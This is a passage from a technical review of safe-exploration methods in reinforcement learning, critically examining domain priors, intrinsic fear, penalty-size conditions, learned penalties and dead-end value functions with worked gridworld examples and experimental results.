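| 3 | 0.05 | 3.85 |

False alarms make exploration more dangerous in a state where the prior has missed the lethal action, because each one blocks a safe alternative. With three false alarms in such a state, a random step takes the robot into the water 96% of the time. Karimpanal and colleagues write that only missed dangers affect the probability of an unsafe action, and that false alarms simply slow down learning. The middle column supports this only for states where the prior has caught the lethal action, since extra false alarms there don't reduce safety.

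The below-average rule can produce this case. Suppose each ordinary step on the island gives a reward of −0.1 and the selection threshold is loose enough to pick the three dry directions, so that each has a Q_P of −0.1. If the agent hasn't yet stepped south while training Q_P, the entry for south is still 0. The average is then −0.075, and only south is not below it. If the source tasks recorded the penalty, every fall lowers the entry for south, and the fault corrects itself after three falls at the learning rate of 0.05 that Karimpanal and colleagues used in their tabular test.

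### From exploratory steps to accidents

The theorem covers only exploratory steps, but greedy steps also hurt a learning agent. If its table for the new task starts with zeros and each step has a cost, blocking an action can make that action look attractive. For example, in a cell 20 steps from the goal in the previous section's grid, the best action is worth −0.87 because of the step costs. If the check has kept the agent from bumping into the wall beside that cell, the entry for the wall is still 0, the highest in the state, so the greedy choice is to walk into the wall. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.95, that entry takes 18 collisions to fall below −0.87, if the other entries have already settled.

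An agent without a prior would also need those collisions, though it would make some of them while exploring. Applying the check to greedy steps as well would prevent most of the collisions. So would copying Q_P into the new table at the start, because the entry for the wall would then begin at −1.

The relative risk also applies to a single visit to one state, whereas experiments usually count accidents over whole episodes. An agent that survives longer has more chances to fall. Over ten random steps from shoreline cells, a perfect prior cuts the chance of at least one fall from 94% to 12%, roughly an eightfold reduction. Over fifty steps, the plain agent is almost certain to fall and the agent with the perfect prior still has a 47% chance, so a twentyfold reduction in risk per step can look like a twofold reduction per episode.

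### Walls in a grid

Karimpanal and colleagues tested the method in three environments.

| | Grid with obstacles | Island Navigation | Safety Gym, 12 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved source tasks | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Episodes on the new task | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Longest episode (steps) | 500 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Trials | 10 | 15 | 3 |

The first is the 21-by-24-cell grid with walls from the previous section. Each episode starts in a random cell. The four source tasks and the new task differ only in the goal's location. Karimpanal and colleagues built the prior from the source tasks, then used it while learning the new one, with ε decaying from 1.

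The tests compared Q-learning and PRQL with and without the prior. PRQL reuses policies from earlier tasks according to how similar those tasks are to the current one. Adding the prior to either learner increased reward and reduced collisions, and the gain in reward was largest at the start, when the agent was acting mostly at random. Both learners with the prior also did better overall than OPS-TL, which selects among old policies while it learns. This comparison is informative because PRQL and OPS-TL also draw on earlier tasks, but they reuse only what those tasks teach about reaching a goal and don't account for the harm done while exploring.

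The measures of safety and "learning performance" overlap, however, because each collision subtracts a point from the return. An agent that bumps into fewer walls scores higher even if it finds the goal no sooner, so part of the improvement in "learning performance" is the safety improvement counted again.

PI-SRL, a rival method, performed slightly better at the start than the domain prior. García and Fernández designed it for dangerous tasks with continuous controls, such as hovering a helicopter or parking a car (*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, 2014). It requires a baseline policy that is safe but not necessarily very good. The agent first copies this policy into a memory of cases, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and an estimated value. In a new situation, it finds the nearest stored case and repeats that action with a little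 random noise to search for a better one. If no stored case is near enough, the agent treats the state as risky and hands control to the baseline policy.

In the grid, PI-SRL hardly improved over the 2,000 episodes, even though it begins with a working policy and should start well. Karimpanal and colleagues describe the policy it learned as very conservative. García and Fernández explain that with no noise the agent never crashes but never discovers anything, and that more noise leads to more discoveries and more damage. The grid may also suit their method badly, because a move north can't be varied slightly, whereas a helicopter can tilt its rotor a little more than it did last time.

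Karimpanal and colleagues also object that PI-SRL needs a safe baseline policy, which may not exist, and that it measures the similarity of states by straight-line distance, which can mislead. For example, two cells on opposite sides of a thin wall are close together, but the same move can be harmless in one and cause a collision in the other. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) keep a cautious policy to fall back on but replace the lookup with a learned probabilistic model of the environment, which they use to decide when to explore and when to return to the cautious policy. They prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning.

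### Water around an island

The second environment is the original island problem from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the agent sees the whole map as a matrix of numbers and has to learn with a neural network. Karimpanal and colleagues created four source tasks by placing the goal at random and solved each with DQN, the standard form of deep Q-learning. They then compared DQN, A2C and Sarsa with an agent that used the prior on a fifth task.

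The agent with the prior earned more reward and stepped into the water less often than any of the three, including Sarsa, which is usually cautious near hazards. The agent with the prior did not need the distance to the nearest water to do this.

The counts of water steps cover only the new task, and the result is less favourable when the source tasks are included. Karimpanal and colleagues trained for 2,000 episodes on each task, so the agent spent 8,000 episodes on the four source tasks without any protection, and the prior then protected it for 2,000. If the agent had to solve the earlier tasks anyway, the prior requires almost no extra training. But if a designer set up those tasks just to obtain a prior, the robot would probably have drowned far more often than if it had learned the one task directly.

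The exploration schedule also limited how much the prior could help. ε started at 1 and decayed by a factor of 0.95 to a minimum of 0.1. If it decayed once per episode, it reached the minimum after 45 episodes, and for the remaining 1,955 the agent chose nine out of ten actions greedily, without checking them against the prior. In that case, most of the direct benefit must have come early, when a plain DQN agent explores almost entirely at random.

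### Hazards on an open floor

The third test is harder. It uses Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced to measure safe exploration. Karimpanal and colleagues chose a task in which a small robot turns and drives on a flat surface towards a goal while avoiding hazards, which are circles on the ground, and they raised the number of hazards to 12. In the standard suite, the robot senses nearby objects by simulated lidar, and the layout changes at the start of every episode. A list of bad coordinates would be out of date after one episode, so a useful prior has to depend on what the robot senses around it.

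The source learner was DDPG, a relative of deep Q-learning for continuous actions. The agent can't compare every continuous action with the average, so Karimpanal and colleagues drew 100 random actions at a time and applied the rule to those. On open floor, the 100 values would differ mainly because of estimation error, so a rule like this should block about half of the actions.

The agent with the prior earned more reward than DDPG without it and was also safer. PPO-Lagrangian was much safer than both but performed poorly on the task. PPO is a widely used method that adjusts a policy in small steps, and the Lagrangian version adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour that grows whenever the agent exceeds its safety limit. Ray and colleagues found a similar trade-off across 18 Safety Gym environments, where PPO-Lagrangian averaged about a quarter of plain PPO's unsafe interactions and about a quarter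 of its return.

Karimpanal and colleagues defend their method by noting that PPO-Lagrangian receives a signal whenever the robot violates the constraint, while the domain prior does not. This is a fair reason not to expect the two methods to perform equally, but it leaves unclear how the prior acquired information about hazards. Safety Gym keeps safety costs separate from the reward, and a robot can drive through a hazard without slowing down. A Q-function learned from the standard reward alone would therefore not distinguish hazards from the rest of the floor, and a prior extracted from it could not mark them as bad. Either the source rewards included some penalty for hazards, or the agent with the prior had fewer collisions for another reason, such as driving more directly to the goal.

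Two details of the design weaken the result further. Karimpanal and colleagues applied the check with a probability proportional to a factor that started at 1 and shrank by 5% after every episode, falling below 0.1 after 45 episodes and below 0.01 after 90. Over the whole run, this is equivalent to about 20 fully protected episodes out of 1,000. They also ran only three trials, which is few for a method like DDPG, whose results can vary greatly between runs. The experiment shows that the method can run with continuous actions, but it is weak evidence for how well the method works there.

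### Moving the walls

A domain prior describes one set of transition rules, so it can become inaccurate when the environment changes. Karimpanal and colleagues tested this with four altered versions of the grid. They added or removed obstacles in three of them, and in the fourth they moved most of the obstacles two cells up and two to the right. For each map they trained two new priors, one starting from the old prior and one from scratch, and tracked the size of the temporal-difference error.

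Starting from the old prior substantially lowered the initial error on the first three maps and slightly raised it on the fourth. In all cases the error declined during training, so the agent could eventually replace the outdated entries.

The prior fails on the fourth map because its table stores warnings by cell number. Adding one obstacle changes the correct entries only around that obstacle. Moving most of the obstacles by two cells puts the bad actions in cells where the old prior has no warning and leaves its old warnings on open floor. The original and shifted maps look alike to a person, but their priors have fewer entries in common than those of two maps that differ by a few obstacles. If the prior had described each cell by its surroundings ("wall to the east"), its warnings would have moved with the walls.

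The test measures how quickly Q_P settles, which is not a measure of safety, and Karimpanal and colleagues didn't count collisions on the altered maps. A small temporal-difference error is also poor evidence that the values are right, as Fujimoto and colleagues found for the closely related Bellman error. The speedup applies only to learning Q_P. To compute pseudo-rewards for an altered map, the agent must first solve tasks on that map without protection from the new prior.

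An agent that relied on the old prior in a changed map would be in more danger. Beside a wall that has moved, the prior misses the collision and may still flag a harmless direction because a wall used to be there. With four actions, these two errors together give a relative risk of 1.32.

### When the agent never leaves the corner

False alarms did little visible harm in the experiments of Karimpanal and colleagues. But when Doan and colleagues reused the domain prior in grids with lava, it stopped their agent from learning the task at all.

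Doan and colleagues used three small maps from the MiniGrid suite, with one, two or three bands of lava between the start and the goal. The agent sees the map as an image and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Entering lava ends the episode. The only reward is for reaching the goal, so an agent learns nothing about the task until it reaches the goal once by luck. They trained each agent for 200,000 steps with three random seeds.

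The DQN agent with the domain prior earned zero reward on all three maps. A plain DQN agent solved them, though it did worse as the lava increased. On the map with two bands, visit counts per cell showed that the plain agent had explored the whole map, while the agent with the prior had stayed in the safe area around its starting corner. Doan and colleagues attribute this failure to the below-average rule, which interferes in almost every state.

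This is plausible because, with three actions, the rule blocks at least one of them wherever the values differ. If it blocks the move forward, a random step goes forward 1.7% of the time instead of 33%. Each such cell makes the agent about twenty times less likely to find a route through it by chance. With frequent rewards, the agent could soon rely on greedy steps, which the rule doesn't affect, but here it has no reward to guide those steps.

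The environment may also have been a poor match for the prior. Lava gives a reward of 0, the same as an ordinary step. An optimal Q-function therefore values a step into lava at 0, and since the episode ends there, the pseudo-reward formula gives 0 − 0, or no penalty. The selection rule can still mark the step as undesirable, because it ends any chance of reaching the goal, but Q_P has no penalty to learn. If Doan and colleagues applied the formula unchanged, the differences in Q_P came mostly from errors in the networks, and the below-average rule acts on any difference, however small. A fixed penalty of −1 for every selected action would avoid this problem.

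Another difficulty is that the four source tasks don't form a single domain. Two were lava maps, and the other two were maps of the same type with walls in place of lava. A step forward that kills the agent on a lava map leaves it standing in place on a wall map.

Doan and colleagues keep the prior, but their agent uses Q_P only when its current state resembles known unsafe states. To make the comparison, they train a network to convert each image into a list of 50 numbers, so that unsafe states end up close together and far from safe ones. The agent stores up to 100 unsafe states. Before each exploratory step, it draws 10 of them, computes their average distance to its current state, and applies the blocking rule only if the average is below 2.5.

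With this addition, the agent solved the tasks. On the maps with one and three bands of lava, it earned the highest reward of the five agents tested, although the results varied widely between seeds on the maps with two and three bands. It also entered lava far less often than plain DQN. The network that recognises unsafe states was trained only on the one-band map, but it still separated safe from unsafe states well enough on the other two.

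The agent with the unrestricted prior entered lava less often than the improved one. This comparison means little because one of the agents barely leaves its corner, and an agent that only turned on the spot would have entered lava less often than either. Doan and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as the usual trade-off between reward and safety.

The remedy gives up part of the domain prior's appeal, because the agent now needs a signal that identifies unsafe states, and Karimpanal and colleagues wanted to avoid an explicit safety function. It's also unclear how much Q_P contributes once the state check is in place. If the networks' errors made moving forward the lowest-valued action almost everywhere, the unrestricted prior would keep the agent in its corner, and the restricted one would stop it from driving forward only near lava. Both results would look much like those Doan and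 colleagues report, even if Q_P contained no information about lava. A comparison with an agent that has no prior, but uses the same state check to block the forward move near lava, would show whether the prior contributes anything.

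## Penalties learned from the agent's own accidents, and how large they must be

Karimpanal and colleagues' method needs several solved tasks to build a domain prior. An agent with only one task can still learn from its own accidents. Ordinary Q-learning does this, but when a neural network stores the values, the agent can forget what it learned and have the same accident again.

### Why a deep Q-network forgets

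A DQN trains on random batches of steps from a replay buffer, which usually holds only the agent's most recent experience. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018, first released in 2016) describes how the agent can return to a fatal action after learning to avoid it. As the agent improves, it has fewer accidents, so fewer of the steps in the buffer show one. Once the last accident has dropped out of the buffer, nothing in the training data keeps the value of the fatal action low. The weights keep changing to fit other states, and that value can drift upwards until the fatal action looks best again. This can't happen in a table, where the robot's entry for stepping south stays at −0.875 until the robot next steps south.

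A bigger buffer only slows the process. Suppose the robot keeps all ten million steps, and 100 of them are falls. With batches of 32 steps, a fall appears in about one of every 3,000 updates. A bigger penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the step it was attached to.

Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, with positions running from 0 to 1. Each turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to the new height. A player who goes past either end falls and dies. The solution is to move right below a certain position and left above it. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but after further training it moved right from every position and walked off the top of the hill.

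### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow a given state within k steps, where k is called the fear radius. When a catastrophe happens, the agent copies the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The fear model then trains on batches that are half danger states, labelled 1, and half safe states, labelled 0. Catastrophes are rare enough that the agent never has to delete old danger states. The designer only has to supply a signal that marks a catastrophe after it has happened.

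The fear model affects behaviour through the target of the Q-network, which becomes

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ is the fear factor. A step into the catastrophe itself costs the full λ. The penalty starts at zero and rises to full strength over a fixed number of steps, because training was more stable that way.

On the island, the robot's best route runs east along the shore. Suppose the fear model outputs 0.6 for the next cell, which also borders the water. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 0.3, which lowers the value of the step east from 0.9 to 0.6. The route that starts north and stays inland, where F is zero, is still worth 0.729, so the robot takes the detour. Intrinsic fear can change which policy is best because, unlike potential shaping, it doesn't add the 0.3 back when the robot leaves the cell.

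The domain prior marks single actions, but the fear model marks whole states, so it penalises the robot for being near the water even if the next step is harmless. The training method also makes the fear model overestimate risk. If danger states make up 1% of the agent's experience but half of every training batch, the model gives an F of 0.5 to a state that led to an accident 1% of the time.

Intrinsic fear also does not prevent the random steps of epsilon-greedy exploration, but it gives the robot an incentive to spend less time on the shoreline, where one of those steps can be fatal.

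### What the fear penalty can cost

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the penalty. They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate, and that the best policy for the original task is in a danger state at most a fraction ε of the time. (This ε is not the exploration rate.) Under these assumptions, the policy that is best under the penalty earns an average reward per step within λε of the optimum.

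To prove this, suppose the agent kept to the original best policy. The penalty would be at most λ on a fraction ε of its steps, so its score would fall by at most λε. The policy that is best under the penalty must score at least as well under it, and removing the penalty cannot lower that policy's score.

In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40. The average reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1, and a bound of 40ε is uninformative unless ε is below 0.025. Here ε is probably larger. With a fear radius of 5 and moves of 0.01, the danger zone covers roughly the last 0.05 at each end of the hill, and the best policy heads towards the top for the reward. A rough calculation with γ at 0.99 suggests that this policy turns back near 0.95, at the border of the danger zone. ε would then be around 0.5, and the theorem would allow a loss of 20. With λ at 0.5, the same ε would allow a loss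 of at most 0.25.

A second theorem covers an imperfect fear model. Its bound on the loss caused by the model's errors is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, but the constant in the proof is 3,200. With λ at 40 and a modestly flexible model class (a VC dimension of 100), the bound falls below 1 only after well over ten million examples. Both theorems concern the reward of the final policy, and neither limits the number of accidents during training.

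### A hill, a pole and three Atari games

On Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs and then survived indefinitely, while the plain DQN kept dying occasionally.

The second problem was Cart-Pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent fails if the pole falls or the cart runs off the screen. A plain DQN settled into a constant rate of failures, although a perfect policy never drops the pole. Intrinsic fear did far better, but only with a large enough fear radius. With a short radius, some runs survived for millions of steps and others failed often. Lipton and colleagues found that in the bad runs the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole. In the good runs, fear values were often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent an earlier, graded warning.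 The researchers then set the radius to 20.

They also tried a simpler fix for forgetting, but a plain DQN that sampled catastrophic states from its buffer more often did no better than an ordinary DQN. This suggests that an agent needs to learn about the states that lead to an accident as well as remember the accident itself.

For the Atari games they counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5.

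| Game | What costs a life | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | hitting an asteroid | more reward and fewer catastrophes |
| Freeway | a car hitting the chicken that the agent steers across a road | learned the game, while a plain DQN earned nothing |
| Seaquest | hitting a fish or running out of oxygen | more reward, similar rate of catastrophes |

The Freeway result has more to do with exploration than with safety. An agent scores only by crossing the whole road, and the randomly exploring DQN never did so in a few thousand episodes. The fear penalty gave the agent with intrinsic fear something to learn from before its first crossing. The agents with intrinsic fear also received a label for every lost life, which the plain DQN did not. A comparison with a DQN that received a fixed penalty for each lost life would have separated the effect of that label from the effect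 of the fear model.

In Seaquest, the method failed at its main purpose. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to trade lives for points.

In all of these problems, intrinsic fear can't prevent the first accidents, though it can stop the agent from repeating them forever. The danger buffer is empty until the first catastrophe, so F has no examples of danger to learn from before then. The gradual phase-in also makes the penalty weakest at the start, when the agent acts most randomly. A fear model from one task could in principle serve as a safety prior for the next task in the same domain, but Lipton and colleagues tested it only within single tasks.

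### How large the penalty has to be

An agent will take a risk if it gains more from it than the penalty takes away. Suppose each ordinary step on the island gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal still gives 1, γ is 0.9, and the penalty for falling into the water is 0.5. A robot d steps from the goal can earn 2 × 0.9ᵈ⁻¹ − 1 by walking there, which is −0.54 at 15 steps. Drowning is worth −0.5 and ends the step losses, so from that distance the best policy is to walk into the water. A penalty of 1 prevents this wherever the robot starts, because wandering on dry land forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, and a robot with a path to the goal can do better.

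*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a general condition for how large the penalty must be. It assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state, and that the designer can say which states are violations, such as a robot lying on the ground. Other states are irrecoverable, meaning that a violation follows whatever the agent does, as when a car is a few metres from a pedestrian and moving too fast to stop. The designer doesn't have to identify the irrecoverable states, but the paper assumes that a violation follows within H steps of entering one.

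In their altered version of the problem, an agent that commits a violation stays there forever and receives −C on every step. To find a sufficient C, they compare the best result of an unsafe action with the worst result of a safe one. At best, the unsafe action earns the maximum reward r_max for H steps and −C from then on:

[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

At worst, the safe action earns the minimum reward r_min forever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if

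r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min

and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The table below gives the thresholds for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Its last column gives C/(1 − γ), the single penalty equivalent to a penalty of C at every step forever.

| Steps until disaster (H) | γᴴ | C must exceed | As a single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.11 | 11 |
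| 100 | 0.366 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,100 |

Up to about a hundred steps, the per-step penalty is of the same order as the rewards. Beyond that it grows exponentially, because it has to offset the discounting of a distant disaster. The required penalty depends on the delay relative to the discount factor, so at a γ of 0.9, a delay of only ten steps already requires a C of 1.87. A designer who doesn't know the longest possible delay can't use the formula safely, which is one reason to keep a separate, undiscounted value function for failure.

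The threshold depends on the reward values themselves as well as the range they span. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 raises the C needed for a ten-step delay from 0.11 to 1.11. When rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that causes a disaster already loses all its future rewards. When they run from −1 to 0, a disaster spares it future negative rewards, and the penalty has to outweigh that relief. By the same formula, with a maximum reward of 1 and a delay of ten steps, C can be zero if every safe step earns at least 0.1. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a study of learned driving with a reward at every step for staying out of danger, reports a similar result. The agent learned safe policies even with a collision penalty of zero, provided that it received no reward after a collision.

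The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. For the island with step costs and an immediate fall, it gives a single penalty of about 2.2, although 1 is enough. The formula gives the higher figure because it allows for the fatal step itself earning the maximum reward.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They prove that in a deterministic system some finite penalty always makes the best policy both safe and optimal for the original constrained task, as does every larger penalty. The designer often can't compute the smallest such penalty, but in theory can simply choose a huge one. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that a huge penalty can lead to poor exploration and make the problem hard to solve numerically, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

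### Using the penalty before the accident

Both results describe the best policy for a given penalty, but an agent starts without that policy. Thomas and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with a learned model of the environment. Their agent starts with data from random actions and trains several neural networks to predict the next state. It uses them to simulate ten-step sequences from states it has visited, and applies the penalty whenever a simulated sequence reaches a violation. It recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards it has seen so far.

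The agent can learn from imagined accidents as well as real ones, because the designer's rule for detecting a fallen robot applies just as easily to imagined states.

In tests with four simulated walking or running robots, the method earned at least as much reward as several safe learning methods without such a model, with a fraction of their violations. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand at higher values, the agent committed substantially fewer violations but gained reward more slowly. They also prove that a theoretical version, which plans for the worst next state the model considers possible, acts safely wherever it can find an action whose worst-case value is high enough. In the experiments, they instead averaged over the models' predictions, because planning for the worst seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore.

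### When accidents are a matter of chance

The calculation changes if the safe action can also end badly, because the agent is then sometimes penalized even when it chooses the safe action. The closer the two actions' risks are, the larger the penalty has to be. Suppose a safe route fails 1% of the time, while a shortcut fails 2% of the time and earns 0.5 more. The penalty for each failure must exceed 0.5/0.01, or 50, to make the safe route better. If the shortcut fails 1.1% of the time, the penalty must exceed 500.

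Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to such cases but report no experiments on it. They call an action irrecoverable if its chance of eventual disaster is at least p whatever the agent does later, and they assume that it then leads to disaster within H steps with a probability of at least q. Their condition on the penalty C works only if qγᴴ is greater than p, but they also note that q can't exceed p, so as written, no penalty satisfies the condition when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The condition could hold only in a domain with a clear gap in risk, where the acceptable actions fail much less often than all the others.

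Very rare accidents are harder still to learn from. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua consider a car whose trips normally have a return between −1 and 1. The penalty must be far larger than 1/p to keep the probability of an accident below p. They suggest a p of one in a billion, so the penalty has to be many billions. A learner then cannot reliably estimate its average return from sample trips, because most samples of a hundred million trips would contain no accident, and a single accident would outweigh all the other trips together. Subtracting a baseline from the returns, the usual way to reduce such noise, only moves the problem to estimating the baseline.

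### Letting the agent set the penalty

In *ROSARL* (reward-only safe reinforcement learning), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe whatever the task's other rewards are. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, since noise may make some risk unavoidable. They bound the penalty above and below using the environment's diameter, which reflects how long an episode can take, and its controllability, which reflects how much the agent's choices can change its chance of failure. The upper bound is the range of the rewards times the diameter, divided by the controllability. With rewards from 0 to 1, a diameter of 20 steps and full controllability, a penalty above 20 is enough. If the agent's choices change the risk by only a tenth as much, the figure rises to 200. They also prove that finding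 the exact penalty is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every large problem.

Their practical method avoids computing either property. In the latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for every unsafe transition. The designer has no new setting to tune, and the method works with any learning algorithm that estimates values.

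On the island with step costs, a cell beside the goal is worth 1 and a cell 15 steps away is worth −0.54. The penalty for falling is the difference, 1.54, which makes falling worse than walking from any of these cells. If the table starts with zeros, however, the difference is also zero, so the first fall goes unpenalized, and the penalty becomes useful only as the agent learns.

The penalty also affects the values from which the agent computes it. Suppose the best state is worth 1, and in the worst state the agent has an even chance of immediate failure whatever it does, with nothing to gain otherwise. For a penalty P, the worst state is worth −P/2, so P must equal 1 + P/2, which makes it 2. If the chance of failure is 90%, the penalty settles at 10. It is sensible that hazards that are harder to avoid lead to larger penalties. But if failure is certain, as on the steep slope, P would have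 to equal 1 + P, and applying the rule literally would raise the penalty without end. The agent or the designer would have to cap it.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their method in a small grid with lava, where an action could fail and move the agent at random. They first tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5. The agent learned to enter the lava when the penalty was small and took longer to learn when it was large. The learned penalty balanced avoiding the lava against learning quickly, and it grew as actions became more likely to fail. The agent took a short path past the lava when its moves were reliable and a longer path when they weren't.

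In a harder Safety Gym task, adding ROSARL's learned penalty to TRPO, a standard policy learning method, produced an agent that failed far less often than plain TRPO and two constrained methods with a budget of zero, but also earned less reward. The constrained methods kept their reward high by taking short, risky routes, which shows that setting a budget of zero doesn't ensure that the learner meets it. ROSARL has a narrower scope than a constraint. It treats every unsafe outcome as the end of the episode and as equally bad, so it can't treat a broken vase as less serious than an injured child.

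### When the penalty makes the agent too cautious

A penalty large enough to make the final policy safe can also prevent the agent from finding that policy. In Mani and colleagues' island experiment, the agent moved back and forth near its starting point after early falls. They found the same behaviour in a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen without dropping it. They trained the hand with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that tries to stay within a cost budget at every update. As they lowered the budget, the hand dropped the pen less often but also learned less. With a budget of 0.01 drops per episode, it learned to keep still.

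They attribute this to primacy bias, the lasting effect of an agent's earliest experiences on its later learning. A known fix is to reset the network from time to time so the agent can learn afresh. On the island, resets hardly improved performance and led to many more falls, since an agent that forgets its early accidents is likely to repeat them.

Their own method, safety representations for policy learning, gives the agent better information about where the danger is. It trains a "steps-to-cost" network alongside the policy. After each episode, the agent labels every state it visited with the number of steps before it reached an unsafe state. If it reached none, the label is the longest distance the network covers, which was 80 steps in Safety Gym and 40 elsewhere. The network learns to predict the distribution of these labels for each state. If a robot often falls from the shoreline cell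 but sometimes walks on safely, the network would predict a high probability for one step and a smaller one for the longest distance. The agent receives this distribution as an extra part of its state description.

The steps-to-cost network and the fear model learn from nearly the same data, namely how soon an accident followed each state. But the steps-to-cost network doesn't change any reward, so the agent can learn that a cell beside the water is risky and still pass through it when the goal is on the other side. Real accidents still incur penalties, and the extra information helps the agent associate those penalties with the right states.

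Mani and colleagues added the representation to several constrained methods and ran each version five times. The results for CPO are typical.

| Task | Performance, without → with | Harm during training, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | return 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 drops |
| Driving in traffic | success rate 9% → 47% | total cost 2,715 → 1,997 |
| Driving to a goal among hazards | return 6.25 → 11.63 | cost per 100 steps 1.61 → 1.49 |
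| Pressing buttons among hazards | return 0.91 → 2.21 | cost per 100 steps 1.64 → 1.53 |

Performance improved much more than safety did. Harm fell by about a quarter in the first two tasks and by about 7% in the two Safety Gym tasks. This is consistent with a method meant to reduce excessive caution, but the robot hand still dropped the pen almost 5,000 times. The success rates in traffic also varied widely between runs.

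Two simpler versions of the method did worse than the complete one. When the extra input was only the expected chance of failure under the current policy, the agent did no better than plain CPO, which already makes a similar estimate. A full distribution learned only from the current policy's steps helped somewhat. The complete method also trains on steps from the agent's last several policies, and probably did best because those policies had visited more of the environment.

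The steps-to-cost network can also serve as a safety prior. Mani and colleagues trained it on the button task, then froze it while a new policy learned the goal task. The new agent learned faster and met its cost limit sooner than plain CPO. In the long run it did worse than an agent that trained its own network on the goal task, because hazards are distributed differently in the two tasks. Continuing to train the old network removed this disadvantage and kept the faster start.

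The network has trouble recognizing danger that is many steps away. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the entrance is already certain to fail, but the network rates the entrance as safe because the failure is so far off.

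## A separate value function for dead-ends

The entrance to the one-way track is a dead-end, a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does. The agent's last chance to avoid the penalty comes before the entrance, but the penalty arrives only at the far end. Discounting shrinks the penalty with every step in between, and the domain prior misses it entirely, as it did on the steep slope. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) train a separate Q-function that estimates only how likely an episode is to end badly, regardless of the task or the delay.

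### The bridge effect

Their method is meant to save training time as well as prevent harm. Suppose the robot stands at one end of a causeway with water on both sides, and the only reward is ten steps ahead. Two of its four actions lead into the water, where a current carries it around for a random number of steps before it sinks. The other two move it forward or back, except that stepping back from the first cell leaves it in place. A robot that acts at random gets across in about one episode in 413,000, and each extra cell makes success 3.7 times rarer.

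Fatemi and colleagues call this combination of many dead-ends and a distant reward the bridge effect. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a Microsoft patent application for the method, defines the effect for an agent that acts uniformly at random. The effect exists if, for any number of steps above one, the agent is less likely to reach a positive reward in that time than to enter a dead-end.

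The agent gets no signal that it has entered a dead-end. The robot can still choose actions in the current, so it spends training time comparing options that make no difference. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states don't solve this, because the open water is unfamiliar too.

### Minus one for a bad ending

The separate Q-function, Q_D, is defined on an auxiliary problem with the same states, actions and transitions as the task. The reward is −1 for entering a bad final state and 0 for every other step, including reaching the goal. Rewards are not discounted.

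An episode ends only once, so its return is −1 if it ends badly and 0 otherwise, and the expected return is minus the probability of a bad ending. The optimal function Q_D∗ gives the highest expected return any policy can achieve, so −Q_D∗(s, a) is the lowest possible probability of a bad ending after taking action a in state s. Stepping off the causeway has a value of −1 whether the robot drifts for two steps or two hundred. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value would be −0.12 for a drift of twenty steps.

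Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, split the probability into three parts:

−Q_D∗(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the action leads directly to a dead-end, F_D is the probability that it immediately ends the episode badly, and M_D is the probability that things go wrong later even if the agent acts as well as possible.

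The security condition limits how often an agent may take a dangerous action. If P_D + F_D is at least λ, the agent must choose that action with a probability of at most 1 − λ. Checking this directly would require knowing all the dead-ends and transition probabilities, but the agent can meet the condition by keeping the probability π(s, a) of each action under a cap:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D∗(s, a)

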